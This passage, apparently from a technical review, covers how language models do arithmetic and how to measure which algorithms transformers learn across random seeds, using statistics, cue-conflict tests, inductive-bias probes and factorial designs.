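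The researchers assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, then ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that matched the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. In the second, they chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt, drawing from all the heuristics that applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

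In the first experiment, the remaining heuristics still favoured the right answer, so the mechanisms are partly redundant. The model's mistakes also suggest this. Prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected mistakes to occur where too few heuristics applied. On the prompts it got wrong, the neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer.

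Later work supports part of this account. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They found a small set of neurons that were important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Rai and colleagues also found that, for every pair of addition variants they tested, at least one variant's circuit transferred to the other.

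However, the copying experiment doesn't show that the neurons compute the sum by heuristics. Naganna and colleagues copied values from layer 16 onwards, where a probe can already decode the answer. Copying neurons that only carry a finished answer to the output would also correct the failure, because both runs have the same answer. The result shows that the formats share neurons late in the computation, but it is weaker evidence about what happens earlier.

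*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, in which language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them with a version of Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads first bring the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert it into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters described the model's activations better than 27 principal components did.

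GPT-J is also one of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, so the two explanations concern the same network. They also overlap, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is a heuristic in one account and part of a circle with a period of 10 in the other. Finding such neurons therefore doesn't favour either explanation. A good fit to a helix doesn't show which is right either, because Feucht and colleagues showed in their Llama study that circular representations can occur without a circular algorithm.

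Range neurons would be more informative. A neuron that reads only a circle with a period of 100 and responds to results from 150 to 180 should respond again from 250 to 280. A neuron that responds only to the first range must also use information about the overall size of the number. The straight part of the helix could supply that information, so even this test would need an intervention that changes the circles and the straight part separately.

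## Measuring algorithmic bias across training runs and along many dimensions

Suppose a researcher trains 20 transformers that differ only in their random seeds and finds that 14 of them, or 70%, use the same algorithm. The algorithmic bias of the training setup is the share that would use this algorithm across an unlimited number of seeds, and 20 runs give only a rough estimate of it.

### How many runs are enough

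A *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the long-run share. If $k$ of $n$ runs use the algorithm and $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Runs that use the algorithm | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
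| 56 of 80 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

With 20 runs, the researcher can't be sure that the algorithm is the more common outcome. Comparing two setups takes even more runs. If the true shares are 70% and 50%, a standard test needs about 93 runs per setup to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even if all 20 runs use the same algorithm, a rival algorithm's true share could still be as high as 14%. The limit is 22% with 12 runs, the most that any configuration in the state-tracking experiments had.

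These figures assume that the runs are independent draws from the setup. In the sorting study, Gatmiry and colleagues varied only the initial weights, so their 26% share of two-stage models applies to one data order. Runs that fit no candidate belong in the total too. Dropping them gives each algorithm's share of the classifiable networks, which can differ a lot from its share of all networks.

### When seeds split into groups

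Two sets of models can have the same average score even if their individual scores are distributed differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds per configuration. On their test sentences, a model that always moves the main auxiliary verb scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%. In one experiment, 90% of the sentences that could influence the choice between these rules favoured the main-auxiliary rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, while some scored 0%.

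An average of 70% could therefore mean that every model applies the rules inconsistently, or that seven models in ten follow one rule perfectly and three follow the other. A histogram of the scores distinguishes these cases, and *Hartigan's dip test* checks whether the apparent groups could be due to chance. It measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The test gave significant evidence of more than one peak in the six-layer population.

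Such splits can make a gradual change look sudden. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. As the models grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen only the jump.

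Exact-match accuracy can exaggerate a split between groups of runs, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures of error and still found the groups. They also found groups in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and training it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. All 80 copies shared their other initial weights, so they are not independent pretraining runs.

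Changing the random seed doesn't always change a model's behavior. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, with three seeds each. On a disagreement scale from 0 to 1, the three seeds differed by 0.061 on average, and by no more than 0.160 in 90% of the 3,264 combinations of phenomenon and configuration. If 10% of seeds produce a particular outcome, three seeds will miss it 73% of the time in any one combination, but frequent splits would have shown up somewhere among so many. However, the scale compresses scores below chance. It counts a gap between 0% and 50% accuracy as only 0.07, although a model that scores 0% could be consistently following the rival rule.

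The shares also depend on when in training the models are tested. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. A share measured at one checkpoint therefore reflects both how often a setup produces an algorithm and how quickly it does so. Separating the two requires measurements at several checkpoints.

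### How data diversity favours an induction head

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out how one property of the training data determines which of two algorithms a small transformer learns. In their task, a special trigger token appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed its first appearance. In `cfdTkbgeT`, where `T` is the trigger, the answer is `k`. Two algorithms give it:

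- An induction head finds the earlier `T` and copies the next token.
- A *positional shortcut* works out where to look from the length of the sequence. Here the second `T` is in position 9, so the shortcut copies the token in position (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

The induction head and the shortcut both always work in training because the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, equals the number between the first answer and the second trigger. In the diagnostic input `cTkfdbgeT`, the two numbers differ, so the induction head still predicts `k` but the shortcut predicts `d`.

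The value of $\ell$ varies from one training sequence to another. Kawata and colleagues measure its diversity with the *max-sum ratio*. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of each value, then

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A low ratio means high diversity. The ratio is 1 if $\ell$ is always 3, and about 0.27 if $\ell$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8.

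The formula reflects how strongly training reinforces each algorithm. The shortcut needs a separate link for every length, such as from position 9 to position 5 and from position 11 to position 6. Each sequence strengthens only the link for its own length, and the strength of the strongest link is proportional to the numerator. The induction head uses the same matching rule at every length, so every sequence strengthens it, which is why the denominator is a sum. The formula divides by $\ell$ because each token initially receives a smaller share of the attention in a longer sequence.

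Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns to copy correctly from any position if the ratio is below one threshold, and fails on some sequences if the ratio is above another. Both thresholds are proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of different trigger tokens, because the induction head has to learn a match for each trigger and its signal is divided among them.

Longer sequences lower the ratio even when the spread stays the same. With lengths from 13 to 18, it falls to about 0.20, but long sequences take more compute to process. The distribution that lowers the ratio to $1/N$ with the least compute makes the probability of length $\ell$ proportional to $\ell$, up to $\ell = N$. For four triggers, lengths 1 to 4 have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

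The experimental trends go in the direction the theory predicts. Accuracy on the diagnostic sequences rose as the range of lengths widened, and more triggers made the task harder. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, though its transition was less sharp. The model's errors show that the label "positional shortcut" covers two procedures. In some errors, the model output the token in the middle position, as the shortcut predicts. In others, it copied from the position that is correct for the shortest training sequences, regardless of the current sequence's length.

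The theory is less general than the experiments. It analyses one large training step for each set of weights. The weights start at zero, so there is no random initialisation and the theory can't be used to predict how runs with different seeds would split. The input to each position also already includes the previous token, which an induction head normally needs an extra attention layer to get.

### What a single score leaves out

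Kawata and colleagues call for measures of algorithmic bias "beyond the induction–shortcut dichotomy". The four Markov-chain predictors already go beyond it, because they differ both in whether they memorise or generalise and in whether they use single-symbol or pair statistics. Reducing several dimensions to one score can lose information, as an invented task with three dimensions shows.

A transformer translates two-letter codes into digits. Each input contains a translation list, then a row of two codes with a star before the one to translate. In training, several algorithms work almost equally well:

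- The list always agrees with one fixed table. The model could store the table (*memorised*) or read the list (*general*).
- The star is always before the first code. The model could translate the first code (*positional*) or find the star (*content-based*).
- Codes that begin with the same letter nearly always have the same digit. The model could use the most common digit for the first letter (*low-order*) or look up both letters (*high-order*).

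Together these choices define eight candidate algorithms, or cells. In the fixed table, codes beginning with `a` translate to 5 and codes beginning with `f` to 6, except that `ab` is 7 and `fg` is 8. On a test input with the list `ab=1, ac=2, ad=2, fg=3, fh=4, fk=4` and the row `ab *fg`, each candidate gives a different answer. The last three columns show how often three hypothetical models follow each candidate over many such inputs.

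| Candidate | Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, content-based, high-order | 3 | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| General, content-based, low-order | 4 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| General, positional, high-order | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| General, positional, low-order | 2 | 2% | 42% | 42% |
| Memorised, content-based, high-order | 8 | 2% | 2% | 42% |
| Memorised, content-based, low-order | 6 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
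| Memorised, positional, high-order | 7 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Memorised, positional, low-order | 5 | 42% | 42% | 2% |
| None of these | 0 or 9 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

On the first dimension, all three models give 48% general answers and 48% memorised ones. But Model B almost always uses a code's position and first letter, while the other two models show no overall bias on those dimensions.

Models A and C have the same score on all three dimensions, but they combine the choices differently. If only the list changes or only the star moves, each model translates a little under half of the codes correctly. If the list changes and the star moves, Model A is still right about as often, but Model C is almost always wrong, because reading the new list and following the star are both needed and it never does both on the same input.

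To describe such combinations, give each cell $c$ a value $s_d(c)$ on each dimension $d$. Let it be $+1$ for general, content-based and high-order, and $-1$ for the alternatives. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in cell $c$, the *preference* on dimension $d$ and the *interaction* between dimensions $d$ and $e$ are

$$m_d = \sum_c s_d(c)\,p_c, \qquad m_{de} = \sum_c s_d(c)\,s_e(c)\,p_c.$$

| Measurement | Model A | Model B | Model C |
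|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for general | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for content-based | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Preference for high-order | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Interaction of general and content-based | +0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Interaction of general and high-order | +0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Interaction of content-based and high-order | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

The three-way interaction is zero for all three models. These seven numbers and the "none of these" share contain the same information as the full profile.

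The last row of the profile also helps identify guessing. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits answers 0 or 9 on 20% of its guesses. A 4% share therefore suggests it guesses on about 20% of inputs, which would account for the 2% in each of the otherwise unused cells. A much larger share, or one digit that keeps appearing, would suggest that the model uses an algorithm missing from the list of candidates.

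### Cue-conflict studies

The clearest precedents come from image recognition, where researchers train a network on images in which several properties, or *cues*, predict the label equally well, then test it on images in which the cues predict different labels. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort simple objects into three classes, which could be predicted from colour, shape, size or orientation alone. They then tested the networks on every combination of these cues. They scored each network once per cue, counting an answer as correct if it matched the class that cue indicated. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

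All three architectures tested, including a vision transformer, strongly preferred colour, and this varied little across ten random initialisations. When the researchers removed colour, the networks mainly used size instead, so a network's preference always depends on which cues are available.

A second experiment, on photographs of faces, supports keeping a "none of these" category. The networks preferred ethnicity as a cue, then gender, then age. But none of the three could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all the cues agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

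When cues differ in reliability, the researcher needs a baseline. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a "core" feature that is right 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that is less reliable but has a stronger signal. Because the features are correlated, even an ideal classifier may make some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined

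$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

where reliance compares how closely a classifier's decisions follow each feature. Linear networks showed little bias. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer showed more, and adding depth increased it. With a strong enough signal, the networks could even prefer the less reliable feature.

A well-known test of shape bias uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The usual score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When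 the networks in their study could choose from all their usual classes, they averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture. When they could choose only from the benchmark's preselected classes, they averaged 20% and 30%. The shape score calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40%, although the networks and images are the same.

The test result also depends on how easy each cue is to recognise. Kim and colleagues found images in which a human could hardly make out the shape, so a texture answer is weak evidence of a preference for texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises the design for reducing recognition to a choice between two cues and overlooking others, such as colour. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a conflict shows which cue a network follows when the two disagree,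 not how much it depends on each cue in ordinary images. In the code task, the corresponding check is to remove or blur one source of information at a time, for instance by leaving the code out of the list.

### Which feature, and how the model uses it

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) introduces a measure with two dimensions: which feature a learner prefers, and whether it applies a rule based on as few features as possible or compares a new item with remembered examples on all their features.

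Their illustration uses coloured shapes with invented names. The learner has to name a green circle after training on one of three sets:

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Example-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | Depends on the preferred feature | Depends on the preferred feature |
| Zero shot | Green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | Dax | Dax |
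| Partial exposure | The zero-shot examples, plus purple circle = fep | Dax | Undecided |

The third set shows that shape doesn't determine the name, since diamonds can be either. A rule-based learner therefore goes by colour. An example-based learner still finds that the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The two scores are

$$\text{feature bias} = A_{\text{conflict}} - 0.5, \qquad \text{example bias} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial}},$$

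where $A$ is the average accuracy on the unseen combination.

In a simple version using points in a plane, Dasgupta and colleagues ran each type of model 20 times. A linear classifier had no example bias, a similarity-based method had a strong one, and small neural networks fell in between. Larger networks were more example-based. The researchers also showed that the correlation between two features in the training data isn't enough to predict what a model will do, because data sets with the same correlation can contain different combinations of those features.

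The method compares models trained on different data, so it measures the bias of a training procedure and can't classify a single finished model. It would also be expensive for large language models, since each condition needs its own training runs.

### Inductive-bias probes

A pretrained model also has a bias in how it learns from further training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) measure this bias with an *inductive-bias probe*, which tests how the model extrapolates from a small new data set. Unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read activations.

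One of their tasks follows a walker along a line of five positions. The model reads moves such as right, left and stay. Starting from position 1, "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so the two sequences have the same *state*. The probe assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to each state, trains the model briefly on a few labelled sequences, and records its predictions for others. Over many random labellings, it calculates two scores:

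- *Respecting state* is high if the model gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state.
- *Distinguishing state* is high if it doesn't consistently give the same label to sequences that end in different states.

Both measures are necessary because a model that labels every input 1 respects state perfectly without distinguishing between any states. The next table gives the results for transformers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In Othello, a board game, the state is the position of all the pieces.

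| Task | Pretrained on move sequences? | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with five positions | No | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line with five positions | Yes | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | No | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Yes | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Pretraining made the Othello model worse at distinguishing boards, even though pretrained models chose legal moves about 90% of the time or more. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by which moves are legal next. They tested this on pairs of different boards and found, as expected, that the models made more similar predictions for pairs with the same legal moves than for pairs with different ones.

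In their most striking case, a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But after further training to predict gravitational force, its outputs implied a different and physically meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems.

The researcher must supply the state description and choose how to sample inputs and labels, so a low score rules out only that description under those choices. The extra training may also change the model's mechanisms. The probe is therefore good evidence about what a model will learn next, but weaker evidence about how it solved its original task. A researcher could run the probe with a different state description for each candidate algorithm, as Vafa and colleagues did on a small scale with boards and legal moves.

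### A procedure for measuring a profile

Researchers routinely compare training runs with different seeds, cross cues in test inputs and estimate interactions from factorial experiments. The full procedure below is my own synthesis of these methods, and I know of no study that has validated it on transformers.

1. **Define the cells.** Write a reference predictor for each combination of choices and use them to find diagnostic inputs.
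2. **Cross the changes.** In the code task, a new list, a moved star and an exceptional code can each be present or absent, which gives eight types of input. Vary the letters, digits and lengths within each type, so that a preference for one digit doesn't look like a preference for an algorithm.
3. **Calculate a profile for every seed.** Record the share of answers in each cell and the "none of these" share, then calculate the preferences and interactions. Compare them with the profile of a suitable baseline, such as an untrained model or an ideal learner.
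4. **Compare the seeds.** Plot their profiles before averaging them, and check whether they differ by more than chance would produce.
5. **Intervene on selected models.** Choose a few from each group of seeds and test the steps that their cells predict.

The second step includes checking the profile against inputs with only one or two of the three changes. The results from inputs with all three predict how often the model should be right on these. If those predictions fail, the model may be reacting to the conflict itself, and its profile under conflict won't describe its ordinary behaviour.

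Cues can also affect one another during training. In the image experiments of *MiMu* (2025), networks could use the background or a watermark as a shortcut. The background alone hurt performance more than the watermark alone, and performance with both was usually in between. Adding the weaker shortcut made the networks depend less on the stronger one. A researcher who measures each cue in separate training runs would miss this interaction.

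The fourth step requires separating variation between seeds from variation between inputs. Suppose seed $i$ gives a certain kind of answer on a share $p_i$ of $n$ independent inputs. Even if all seeds had the same long-run share, their measured shares would vary by about $p(1-p)/n$. The variance due to the seeds is approximately

$$\text{Var}(p_i) - \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{n}.$$

Similar seeds can look different when each has only a few cases. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) studied networks that sometimes reach the right final label through wrong intermediate values. Over ten seeds, 28 of 94 such cases (29.8%) were of one type, with shares from 20% to 50% in individual seeds. With only about nine cases per seed, even if all ten seeds had the same long-run share, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points and a typical gap of over 40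 points between the highest and lowest seeds. The observed gap of 30 points is therefore no evidence that the seeds differ.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports the opposite result. The researchers pretrained BERT from several seeds, trained five models from each pretrained copy to work out what pronouns refer to, and measured each model's gender bias. When they averaged the bias over each seed's five models, the averages were 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. When they instead grouped the models into random fives, ignoring the seeds, the spread fell to ± 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining. The same shuffle works for any number in an algorithmic profile.

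Testing more inputs can't make up for having few seeds. Twenty models tested on 1,000 inputs each give 20,000 answers but only 20 samples from the training setup. A confidence interval for the setup should come from resampling whole models as well as inputs.

The last step can partly follow the Pythia study, in which Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one before it. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. They selected those heads by their effect on the same prompt, so using new prompts would be a stricter test. In the code task, the researcher could swap the activation that should hold the star's location between two inputs. The answer should change if the model is content-based and stay the same if it is positional.

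### Choosing the dimensions

A dimension is worth including if the model will receive inputs on which it matters. If the star will always come before the first code, whether a model is positional or content-based has no practical effect. The researcher should also choose the dimensions before looking at the results.

Some dimensions can't vary independently. If the fixed table had no exceptions, a memorised table of first letters and a memorised table of whole codes would agree on every code in the training data. The researcher would then have to either merge the two cells or test them with interventions.

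Sequences defined by a recurrence provide another example. Suppose each bit is the sum of the previous three, modulo 2, as in 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Every bit then equals the one four places earlier, so a model can either combine three nearby values or copy one further away. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) studied such shortcuts in transformers. When the shortcut's delay was short, the models learned it easily but had difficulty learning the original rule. At intermediate delays, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. Because the shortcut uses fewer values but looks further back, a researcher can't tell which of these differences the models respond to without comparing several recurrences.

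Dividing a dimension into two categories can also discard information, as it would have in the coin task.

### The cost of crossing

Each additional two-way dimension doubles the number of cells, so three dimensions give eight cells, six give 64 and ten give 1,024. Running a trained model on more inputs usually takes little compute, but building inputs on which 64 candidates all give different answers may be impossible. The researcher can instead cross two or three dimensions at a time, but this misses interactions among the rest.

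Testing every combination of training settings takes many more runs. Five settings with two options each make 32 combinations, so 20 seeds for each would require 640 runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a *fractional factorial design* to reduce the number of runs. It tested five changes to a small language model in 16 of the 32 combinations, with two seeds each, for a total of 32 runs. Each change was present in 16 runs and absent in the other 16, so every comparison could still use all the runs. The largest improvements mostly added up, although some smaller interactions appeared with both seeds.

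Two seeds per combination can be enough to measure average loss, which tends to vary little between runs. They are too few to estimate how often a single combination produces a given algorithm, because the observed share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even with 16 runs in each group, a comparison will detect only large differences in this share.

A fractional design also makes some effects indistinguishable, a problem known as *aliasing*. With three settings coded as $+1$ or $-1$, a researcher could halve the number of combinations by testing only the four whose product is $+1$. In all four, the first setting equals the product of the other two, so its effect cannot be separated from their interaction. Such a design is risky where strong interactions are likely, and data, architecture and initial weights have all shifted the choice of algorithm in the experiments so far. A reasonable compromise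 is to screen many settings with a fractional design, then fully cross the two or three most influential ones with at least 80 seeds per combination, using models small enough to train that many times.
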